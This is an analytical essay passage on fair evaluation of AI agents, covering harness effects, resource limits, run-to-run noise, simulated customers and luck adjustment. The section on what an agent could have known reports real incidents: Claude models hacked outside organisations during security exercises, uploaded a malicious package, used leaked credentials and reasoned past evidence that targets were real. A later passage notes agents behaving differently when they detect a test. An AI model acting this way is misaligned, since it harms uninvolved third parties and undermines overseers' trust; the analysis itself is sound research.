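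The researchers then left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Four of the seven models still got everything right, one scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero. Judgement doesn't explain all of the difference in scores, because some weaker models failed to write out and submit a long list of records.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that designers can claim their benchmark measures a model's decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model. Otherwise, they should either return the decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. This is very close to Campbell's rule for individuals and units. Relabelling the score takes almost no work and suits a company that intends to use the same harness.

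### Two tests of control

Campbell does not explain how to establish what somebody controls, but two questions help considerably. Could the agent have changed the result by taking a different action available to it? And could it have known that from what it had seen? If both answers are yes, the evaluator can reasonably hold the agent responsible for that part of the result. Otherwise, the evaluator can attribute that part to the surroundings, at least provisionally.

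Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give a formal condition much like the first question. For some pair of actions, a₁ and a₂, the average result must differ:

E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]

Here A is the action the agent takes and Y is the result. The condition uses averages because chance can decide a single trial whatever the agent does. The agents under test must also vary in what they choose. In one version of the trade benchmark, a model that met a fault could retry or skip the page. No model skipped in 120 trials, so the results could not show whether skipping would have been better. The researchers recommend running simple scripts beforehand, such as one that always retries and one that always skips.

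In a follow-up, the researchers limited the number of requests and tightened the limit partway through some trials. All three models scored lower in those trials, but the score of one of these scripts, which always retried, fell even more. With no requests to spare, retrying and skipping led to the same result, so the models' lower scores were not evidence of bad decisions.

The first question can easily lead people to blame an agent for too much, because after a failure somebody can nearly always name an action that would have prevented it. The sales agent, for example, could have closed the deal by giving the product away. "Available" therefore has to mean permitted as well as possible, and the company has to say what it permits.

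An evaluator who asks this question can also miss a bad action when something else would have caused the same failure. If the agent misquotes a price to a firm that has already gone bankrupt, no other quote would have made the sale. The evaluator is right not to blame the agent for the lost sale, but a rating of the agent's actions should still count the misquote as poor work.

The second question has a different weakness, because agents partly control what they see. An agent that never opens a customer's file can't learn from it that the customer has cancelled. An evaluator who applied the question literally would reward the agent for not looking. The question therefore has to cover whatever the agent could have looked up with reasonable effort, and the evaluator has to decide how much checking was reasonable. The unit being scored matters here too, because a harness with limited memory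 may delete something the model saw an hour earlier.

### A payment service that times out

Suppose the sales agent takes payments through a service that times out on 10% of calls, independently each time. An agent that never retries gets a confirmation for 90% of payments. One that retries once gets a confirmation for 99%, because both calls time out only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and one that retries twice gets 99.9%.

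The agent can't prevent a call from timing out, so that fault belongs to the environment. But it can see from the error message that the call failed, and it can reduce the effect by retrying. The 9 percentage points that the first retry would recover are therefore within the agent's control. If the harness retries automatically, however, the model controls none of this and should get neither credit nor blame.

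The numbers depend on the timeouts being independent. If the service goes down completely for a tenth of the time, immediate retries fail as well, and all three agents succeed 90% of the time. Waiting would help, but after one timeout the agent can't tell an outage from a random failure. If both seem equally likely then, two more timeouts in a row make an outage about 99% likely, because random failures would produce them only 1% of the time. An agent that still retries immediately is making a mistake it could have recognised.

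Retrying can also take a payment twice, which the confirmation rate does not show. A timeout means only that no reply arrived, so the service may already have taken the money. Suppose this happens in half of the timeouts, and the agent can look up whether a payment went through.

| What the agent does after a timeout | Payments confirmed | Customer charged once | Charged twice | Never charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
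| Gives up | 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Retries once without checking | 99% | 95% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Checks, and retries once if there was no charge | 99.75% | 99.75% | 0% | 0.25% |

Retrying blindly raises the confirmation rate from 90% to 99% but doesn't increase the number of customers charged correctly. It mostly turns missed payments into double charges, which are probably worse. An agent that can check whether the first charge went through, but doesn't, is responsible for those double charges, because checking would have prevented them and anyone who handles payments should know that a charge can go through even when the request times out.

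If the company gave the agent no way to check, the best available action may be to stop and tell a person. If the tool description wrongly says that a timeout means no charge, the model's mistake in relying on it is excusable, and the company is at fault.

### What the agent could have known

It is harder to judge what an agent knew when the evidence is mixed, as it was in a series of real break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. The company disclosed three in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into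 real organisations' systems.

Anthropic now faults the models for the incidents, even though the false prompt seems to excuse them. It says they showed "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling the internet a simulation, but it withdrew that view in September.

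Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic showed the outputs of the model's tools one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite even, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was working on a task, but it does show that the evidence was there and that the model could recognize it.

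Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The exercise's designers had failed to specify in the prompt which systems the model could attack, but the model hardly ever questioned its assumption. Anthropic calls this reckless, which seems fair for an agent about to download a real company's user records. The same lack of checking might be excusable if the agent were only reading a public web page.

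The second question is also too lenient if it covers only what an agent could have known for certain. When researchers replayed part of the incident and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it put the chance at 5% in one exchange, then defended carrying on. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger is more than enough reason to stop. When an action could do serious harm, the evaluator should ask whether the agent had grounds for suspicion.

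An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 has a better excuse than the others. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, largely for that reason. The model could not end the trial without a working harness, but it could have avoided breaking into somebody else's machine while it was stuck.

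Anthropic's overall judgement treats the configuration error as the immediate cause and the models' behaviour as a second failure. This fits the two questions well, because no model could have prevented the error, but any of them could have left the outside systems alone. A score for the whole test system, including the people who set it up, would cover both failures. Anthropic is judging its own models and changed its judgement within about six weeks, so the independent investigation it has commissioned from METR may change that judgement again.

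### Whether there is an individual to score

Some researchers doubt that an evaluator can separate an agent from its surroundings. In their position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) write that behaviour "isn't cleanly separable from its context" and that the relevant unit is now the "agent-in-environment". An agent's next action depends on how the environment responded to its last one. They recommend changing one feature of a realistic environment at a time to see how the agent's behaviour changes. In one such study, they varied prices, ratings and other features of an online shop and found that agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were. They would still keep outcome tests, which they consider effective when the outcome captures the property the evaluator wants to measure.

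Cherep and colleagues' position conflicts with Campbell's less than it first appears to. When Campbell compares people, he assumes that the situation stays constant, not that it has no effect. The shop experiment relies on a similar separation, because a change in behaviour can be attributed to the shop only if the agent stays the same. But Cherep and colleagues are right that a score describes an agent under particular conditions. The reversed rankings are good evidence for this, because whether DeepSeek or MiniMax is better at repairing software depends on the harness.

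Campbell recognised the same difficulty in organisations. A new technology may suit some workers and be far too difficult for others, so an analyst cannot subtract its effect as a fixed amount. He says there is no general answer to how much of the variation in organisations' productivity comes from individuals.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that an agent is a separate individual. People's behaviour at work depends on things like motivation, identity and trust, while the behaviour of a group of agents depends on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. An agent reviews a document because its instructions assign it that role, and it has no professional identity to maintain. A salesperson's reputation can still be useful to her next employer, but an agent with a new prompt and different tools may behave so differently that its old record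 is of little use.

The same flexibility makes it easier to separate an agent from its equipment by experiment. A company can't have one salesperson repeat the same day four times with different equipment, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did roughly that with their models. So although the boundary around an AI agent is more arbitrary than the boundary around a person, an evaluator can learn much more about what lies on each side of it.

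*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the individual agent, but as a member of an organisation. Its taxonomy separates four kinds of result. Task outcomes concern whether the work is right. Coordination outcomes concern whether the agent dealt successfully with other people's work that its own work depended on. Organisational conduct covers respect for confidentiality, approvals and other people's right to decide. Resource and time outcomes cover the budget and the deadline. For example, an agent might make the right strategic recommendation but bypass a required approval.

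Barres and colleagues call all of these "performance outcomes", but their categories divide fairly easily along Campbell's lines. Organisational conduct is performance in his sense, the task outcome is usually effectiveness, and the resources used help determine productivity. Coordination is harder to classify. In one of their examples, a human resources employee has to work out staff service dates after a merger, using information from an outside consultant and several other sources. If the consultant replies late, the evaluator has to ask whether an earlier request would have helped and whether the agent knew about the deadline.

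They also say that the ability to work within an organisation "sits with the agent", although it varies from one organisation to another. This is a weaker version of Campbell's separable individual, but more believable for AI agents. It does not settle where the agent ends and its environment begins. Barres and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment, while *MedicalHarness* includes the choice of tool descriptions in the agent, so responsibility for the price without tax might depend on which definition is used.

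Most benchmarks avoid these problems by leaving out the organisation. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, were described as including any of six organisational conditions, such as divided authority or information scattered among several people. A language model coded the benchmarks from their papers, so the count may miss conditions that the papers do not describe. In a typical benchmark, the agent already has the information and authority it needs and nobody else changes anything while it works, so an evaluator does not have to separate the agent's contribution from that of colleagues.

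## Holding the environment constant

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as the environment, the most direct way to keep it from distorting a comparison is Campbell's experimental method of giving every agent an identical copy. If one agent then succeeds more often, the evaluator has good reason to credit the agent.

The copies have to be fresh as well as identical. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it could read the git history (a log of changes to the code) from earlier trials. Leftover files or exhausted memory can also make several trials fail for the same reason, so an evaluator who counts those failures separately is counting one fault several times.

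### Memory limits

Even fresh copies of an environment can differ in ways nobody intended. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, each Terminal-Bench task is a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment (a packaged computer system that runs in isolation) and a test script. Version 2.0 also includes recommended processing power and memory for each task. Following these recommendations may still not give every agent the same computer.

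Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, reports that the company's scores did not match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in the machines. The software that runs these environments uses two memory figures, the amount it reserves for a task and the amount at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed the figure temporarily.

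To measure the effect, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No reliable difference (p = 0.40) |
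| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

A p-value of 0.40 means that if the extra resources had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time. Errors fell by nearly two thirds between the first two settings in the table, but the success rate barely changed because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond three times the recommended amount, the errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that avoided an error had succeeded, those trials would account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the gain to agents using the extra resources for approaches that need them, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. On 227 of its problems,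 with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a floor of computing resources that the system guarantees for each task and a higher ceiling at which it stops the trial. The ceiling should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes, but low enough that scores at the floor and the ceiling differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met both conditions.

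The rule can miss a real difference that is not statistically reliable. Scores in the moderate range of settings varied by almost 2 points. The noisier an evaluation is, the larger the differences that will pass Anthropic's check, so a ceiling that changes the results considerably could pass if the test is small. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and run enough trials to detect it.

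Some conditions are also hard to hold constant. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, although it has not measured this. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on a leaderboard until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### How equal limits favour some strategies

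Giving different models the same limits raises another problem, because they approach tasks differently. One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python libraries for data science. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but if memory is tight, it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory.

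Suppose an evaluator compares an agent of each kind. Only the second passes under a tight limit, but both may pass under a generous one. The evaluator would draw different conclusions from the two tests, even though both agents faced the same conditions in each. Anthropic considers both lean and resource-hungry problem-solving legitimate things to test, provided the evaluator reports the limit. If the first agent could have checked the available memory before installing anything, its failure is evidence of poor judgement. If it had no way to see the limit, the failure mostly reflects a habit that did not suit the machine.

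Time limits have a similar effect, as Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software*. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 mainly made the models slower, but an evaluator who saw only the standard results might conclude that it made them less capable.

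Buchanan and colleagues suggest providing at least 1.5 times as much of each resource as a known correct solution needs. This guarantees that the task is feasible, though perhaps not for an agent that has to find the solution first, because failed attempts also use time and memory.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Every task has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

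With such a generous time limit, an agent that takes seven hours gets the same score as one that takes seven minutes. This suits a laboratory that wants to know whether a model can do the task at all. A company paying for the computing would need a separate measure of cost, because slow work no longer lowers the success rate.

Conditions also have to stay the same between releases of a benchmark, or old scores can't be compared with new ones. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what evaluators must redo. If the tasks or the agent's resources change, evaluators must run the agents again. If the grader changes, they only need to regrade existing trials. If only the documentation changes, the old results remain valid.

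### Faults in tasks and graders

An environment can be the same for every agent and still be faulty. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers had people and language models review the tasks, and tested whether agents could cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports that were still open. Buchanan and colleagues then audited the benchmark and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In the audit, AI agents gathered evidence and proposed repairs, and people made the final decisions.

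In 16 of these tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. One grader required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, although the instructions did not mention this. Eight tasks had problems with their resources or environment. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. (Some tasks had more than one problem.) Two agents that take one of those 12 tasks six months apart do not face the same environment, even if nobody has edited the task.

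A fault shared by all agents can still distort a comparison between them. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired versions. The order of the agents stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. But individual scores shifted by up to 12 points, and some agents moved by as many as three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. The faults had lowered the better agents' scores more, because most of the repaired tasks were hard and an agent that seldom solved hard tasks had little to gain from the repairs.

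Much of the improvement came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%. The graders had often been rejecting valid solutions. Anthropic suggests that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, had faults of this kind and a restrictive harness as well. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team wanted to compare models head to head, in the same environment and with the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with that harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried a less restrictive harness based on Claude Code and found several faults in the evaluation. The grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was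 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. With the new harness and the corrections, the model scored 95%.

On the leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.2% with the original harness, CORE-Agent, and *Claude Code* lists 77.8% with the new one. About 36 points of the rise came with the new harness and about 17 with the corrected grading. The split might have been different if the team had corrected the grading first, since a model has to produce an answer before a grader can wrongly reject it. The team accepted the result, and *CORE-Bench Hard*, the page for the hardest version of the test, now describes the benchmark as solved.

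Requiring the same harness was a reasonable attempt at fairness, but the harness suited some models much better than others. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) presents a corrected version of CORE-Bench, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI, its own developer's harness. Comparing the two models in CORE-Agent would give both the same harness but tell a buyer very little about how GPT-5.4 works in the harness the buyer would use.

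The opposite approach is to let each model use whichever harness suits it best. Epoch AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench does this by listing only the best combination for each model. But this isn't neutral either, because a model that people have tried in ten harnesses has had ten chances at a high score. Which approach is better depends on whether the evaluator is scoring models alone or complete agents.

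### Repeating the same trial

An agent's results vary even if the evaluator changes nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of three models in two harnesses and at two settings, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 trials in total. The same agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of its ten runs an evaluator saw.

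They also varied temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses the next token. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, its output varies between runs because the computers that run it round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average, still exceeded 1.5 points in some cases. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

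Lowering the temperature could also make an agent worse. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who set the temperature to zero for a more repeatable comparison would have measured a much weaker agent, and the scores would still have varied.

The variation between runs can be much greater on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679. The researchers rule out chance in the environment because they reset the software to the same state before each run. If they are right, the variation comes from the model and the computers running it. An employer would treat similar inconsistency in a person as part of that person's performance, and an evaluator can do the same with an agent. This is less fair if the computers belong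 to somebody else and the evaluator is scoring only the model.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe inconsistency with two measures. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 52.9%, and the chance that all five would succeed was 15.5%. The first measure matters to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but a company whose agent has to answer every customer properly should care more about the second.

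They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents with one run each will differ by 3 points or more in about one comparison out of six. With ten runs each, their averages would almost never differ that much by chance.

### Simulated customers

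Many tasks involve another person, such as a customer, who is much harder to copy than a computer. Test designers usually have a second language model play the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. Every agent then faces the same model with the same instructions, but the conversations still differ because the simulated customer responds to what each agent writes.

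In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each task once per simulated customer, so chance probably explains some of the 15-point gap, but the gap is far larger than the differences between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

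The simulated customer broke its own instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful trials. Most often it gave information too early, for instance by opening with its name and phone number instead of waiting for the agent to ask. This had little effect on the success rate, but in successful trials the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, and it got full marks without gathering the information itself. In another successful trial, the customer claimed to be turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did. These counts are somewhat uncertain, since a language model both wrote and applied the criteria for judging the customers, and a researcher checked only a small sample.

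Real customers are often harder for an agent to help than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulated customers were more cooperative and supplied more information at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and brief in 1%, compared with 29% for people.

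Simulated customers can make some tasks easier for an agent and others harder. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and had people play the customer in 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. But on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. The way they chose the tasks may explain part of this second result. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the tasks that seemed hardest may just have had unlucky runs.

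The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the gap was widest among people aged 55 and over. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, even if it follows its instructions exactly.

Making the simulation more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one model to correct the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

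An unrealistic simulated customer might still be good enough for comparing agents if it raised or lowered all their scores by about the same amount. It may not, because a customer who volunteers everything removes the advantage of an agent that is good at asking questions. But all three studies relied mainly on a single agent, so they do not show whether real people would change the ranking of agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

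### Typical and maximum performance

The supermarket study described earlier suggests that standardising a test can also change how people behave when they take it. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli published the study in 1988 and used it to distinguish typical from maximum performance. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson list three conditions that produce maximum performance: people know that somebody is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep concentrating. A standardised test of a checkout worker easily meets all three conditions, none of which holds very well during an ordinary afternoon at the till.

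Klehe and Anderson tested the explanation with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer products online. The task was deliberately tedious, and eight other students left early because they found it too boring or strenuous. Under maximum conditions, the students tried harder, and their results were less closely related to differences in effort and more closely related to differences in knowledge and skill. A standardised test can therefore be a better measure of ability than everyday work, but a worse guide to what somebody will do on the job.

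The correlation of 0.42 that Campbell and Wiernik cite between the two kinds of performance comes from a meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman (2012), *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*. Squared, it means that differences in people's best work account for only about 18% of the variance in their usual work. The relationship also varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting of the study. Applying the figure to AI agents would be a mistake, because the relationship may be much stronger or weaker for them.

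The conditions that produce maximum performance do have rough counterparts for agents. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning to do, and a laboratory may test a model at the highest setting while a company uses a cheaper one. Test tasks end within hours, but a deployed agent may work for weeks and accumulate a long memory of earlier jobs. An agent may also behave more carefully when it detects signs of a test than it would at work.

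An evaluator can correct some of these differences more easily for agents than for people. The evaluator can't set an employee's motivation during a test to its usual level at work, but can run an agent with the same reasoning setting, harness and time limit that the company will use. Anthropic considers it essential that an agent work in roughly the same way in a test as it does in use.

The tasks also have to resemble the job. Campbell cautions that a standardised sample of work may require different knowledge and skills from the job it represents. According to Anthropic, Qodo, which makes code review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's improvement on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests in which the model worked as an agent. Anthropic also recommends monitoring agents after release, since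 even a carefully run test can give false confidence if real users behave differently.

Evaluators can run every agent under several memory limits and with several simulated customers instead of choosing a single set of conditions. This keeps the comparison equal and shows whether the same agent wins throughout. Seshadri and colleagues call for reporting results across several customer models, and Buchanan and colleagues support testing how much scores depend on the resource budget. The number of trials grows quickly, though. Three memory limits, three simulated customers and ten runs of each combination come to 90 trials per task for every agent. If one agent leads under all nine combinations, its lead probably does not depend on those conditions. If the leader changes, a company choosing between the agents should rely most on the combination closest to its own conditions.

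## Adjusting results for luck and difficulty

An evaluator can't always test agents under the same conditions. A company can't give two AI sales agents the same live customer on the same afternoon, and each day in a stock market happens only once. In such settings, the evaluator has to let the conditions vary and then adjust for the differences, which is Campbell's statistical way of holding the situation constant.

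### Random assignment, norms and value-added scores

Campbell and Wiernik accept some sales figures as measures of performance, such as the donations raised by call centre staff whose employer assigns them telephone numbers at random. Nobody gets a generous list except by chance, so lasting differences in donations come from the callers. Short-term differences may still be luck. If 5% of people donate, two equally good callers who each ring 1,000 numbers can expect about 50 donations each, but their totals will differ by 10 or more about a third of the time.

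Campbell and Wiernik also allow an employer to compare each person's sales with the norm for economically similar areas. By that standard, an AI agent that wins 5% of its customers where 3% is usual has done better than one that wins 6% where 8% is usual. But the norm comes from what other sellers achieved, so it reflects their skill as well as the wealth of the area. If a company sends its best agents to its richest districts, the norm there will be too high and good agents will look ordinary.

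Value-added models judge a teacher by how much pupils' test scores rise during the year, after adjusting for differences between classes. Schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random, and Campbell and Wiernik consider this statistical adjustment highly problematic. They agree with a 2013 review in which Haertel concluded that the gains are full of error and irrelevant variation and do not measure teachers' performance.

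A company that sends its most difficult customers to its strongest agent creates the same problem. Suppose the strong agent satisfies 95% of easy customers and 60% of difficult ones, while a weaker agent satisfies 90% and 40%. The strong agent does better with both groups, but if four fifths of its customers are difficult and only one fifth of the weaker agent's are, it satisfies 67% overall and the weaker agent 80%. An evaluator who knows which customers were difficult can compare the agents within each group. If nobody recorded the difficulty, the evaluator can't recover it from the totals, and assigning customers at random is much safer.

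### Results that do not repeat

Even a fair comparison of results is useless if the differences don't last. This may be true of the mutual fund managers mentioned earlier. Campbell and Wiernik cite two 1997 studies, by Carhart and by Sauer, for the claim that the managers' results aren't reliable from year to year.

Averaging over more years helps only if single years agree at least slightly. If *r* is the correlation between the results of two single periods, a standard formula in psychology gives the reliability of an average over *k* periods:

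reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With *r* = 0.1, ten periods give a reliability of about 0.53. With *r* = 0, any number of periods gives zero.

A near-zero correlation can mean that the managers are equally good or that luck hides the differences between them. An evaluator can collect more results and hope the luck averages out, which may take decades for a fund, or estimate luck's effect on each result and subtract it.

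### Dividing a return between the agent and chance

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows how to adjust results exactly for luck if the probabilities are known. An agent acts in a series of situations and collects rewards, whose total is called the return. The environment responds to each action partly at random, and Pan and Schölkopf treat that response as the move of a second, imaginary player called nature.

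The calculation needs a reference policy, which is a fixed rule for choosing actions. Let V(s) be the average return from situation *s* onwards if the reference policy makes every remaining choice. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the agent takes action *a* now and the reference policy makes the choices after that. Then each step has two parts:

A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

B = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

Here *r* is the reward at that step and *s′* is the situation that follows. A is the advantage, or how much better the action is on average than what the reference policy would have done. B is nature's contribution, the difference between what happened and the average for that action.

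Adding the two gives r + V(s′) − V(s). Over a whole task, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. V is zero once the task has ended, which leaves

G = V(s₀) + ΣA + ΣB

The return G is therefore the value of the starting situation, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, plus luck. (This version omits Pan and Schölkopf's discounting of later rewards.) The luck terms average zero because Q(s, a) is defined as the average of r + V(s′) for that action. An agent can't get good luck on average by acting differently, because an action with better average results has a higher Q, which raises the action's advantage.

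Suppose the sales agent must choose between two offers. Offer A has a 30% chance of selling for $100, so it earns $30 on average. Offer B has a 50% chance of selling for $40, so it earns $20 on average. A reference policy that picks each offer half the time earns $25 on average.

| Choice and result | Revenue | Starting value | Advantage of the choice | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A, sale | $100 | 25 | +5 | +70 |
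| Offer A, no sale | $0 | 25 | +5 | −30 |
| Offer B, sale | $40 | 25 | −5 | +20 |
| Offer B, no sale | $0 | 25 | −5 | −20 |

If one agent picks A and sells nothing, its return is 25 + 5 − 30 = 0. If another picks B and makes a sale, its return is 25 − 5 + 20 = 40. The second agent earned $40 more despite making the worse choice.

This happens often. When one agent offers A and the other offers B, the agent with B earns more 35% of the time, because A fails with probability 0.7 and B succeeds with probability 0.5. The agent with A earns more only 30% of the time, and otherwise neither sells anything. An evaluator who counted how often each agent earned more would eventually conclude, confidently, that B was the better offer.

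Average revenue would give the right answer, but slowly. The variance of revenue is 100² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2,100 for offer A and 40² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 400 for offer B, and the averages differ by $10. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials each agent needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2,100 + 400) / 10² ≈ 196

With the luck subtracted, offer A scores $30 every time and offer B scores $20 every time, so one trial of each is enough to compare them. But the calculation requires the exact probability of each sale.

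### Why agents need the same reference policy

Measuring each agent against its own usual behaviour would make all agents look equally good. An agent that always picks offer A averages $30 and one that always picks offer B averages $20, yet each has an advantage of zero over itself. Against a common reference of $25, the first agent scores +5 and the second −5, and the gap of 10 is the true difference in their average revenue.

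The choice of reference policy does not change the gap between agents' average scores, provided the agents start from the same situation. An agent's advantages add up, on average, to its average return minus the reference policy's, so a better reference lowers every agent's average score by the same amount.

The choice of reference policy can, however, change which actions get the credit. Suppose a free trial costs the company $10 and leads to a $50 sale if, and only if, the agent follows up. An agent that gives the trial and follows up earns $40. If the reference policy neither gives trials nor follows up, the trial has an advantage of −10 and the follow-up +50. If the reference policy doesn't give trials but would follow up on one, the trial has an advantage of +40 and the follow-up zero. An engineer might read the first set of scores as a reason to stop giving free trials, although the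 agent did nothing wrong. So a value model always includes somebody's view of what a sensible agent would do next, and this affects the scores of single actions much more than the total.

### How AIVAT removes luck from poker

Poker suits this kind of adjustment because the odds of the cards are known, and needs it because luck can obscure even large differences in skill. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Professionals consider this a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

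As Burch, Schmid and colleagues explain in *AIVAT* (2016), their method corrects the chips a player won for events whose probabilities the evaluator knows. For each event, it adds

Σ p(a)·u(a) − u(o)

where p(a) is the probability of each possible event, u(a) is an estimate of how good the player's position would be after it, and *o* is the event that occurred. If the dealer turns over a card that helps the player, u(o) is above the average and the correction is negative. An unlucky card produces a positive correction.

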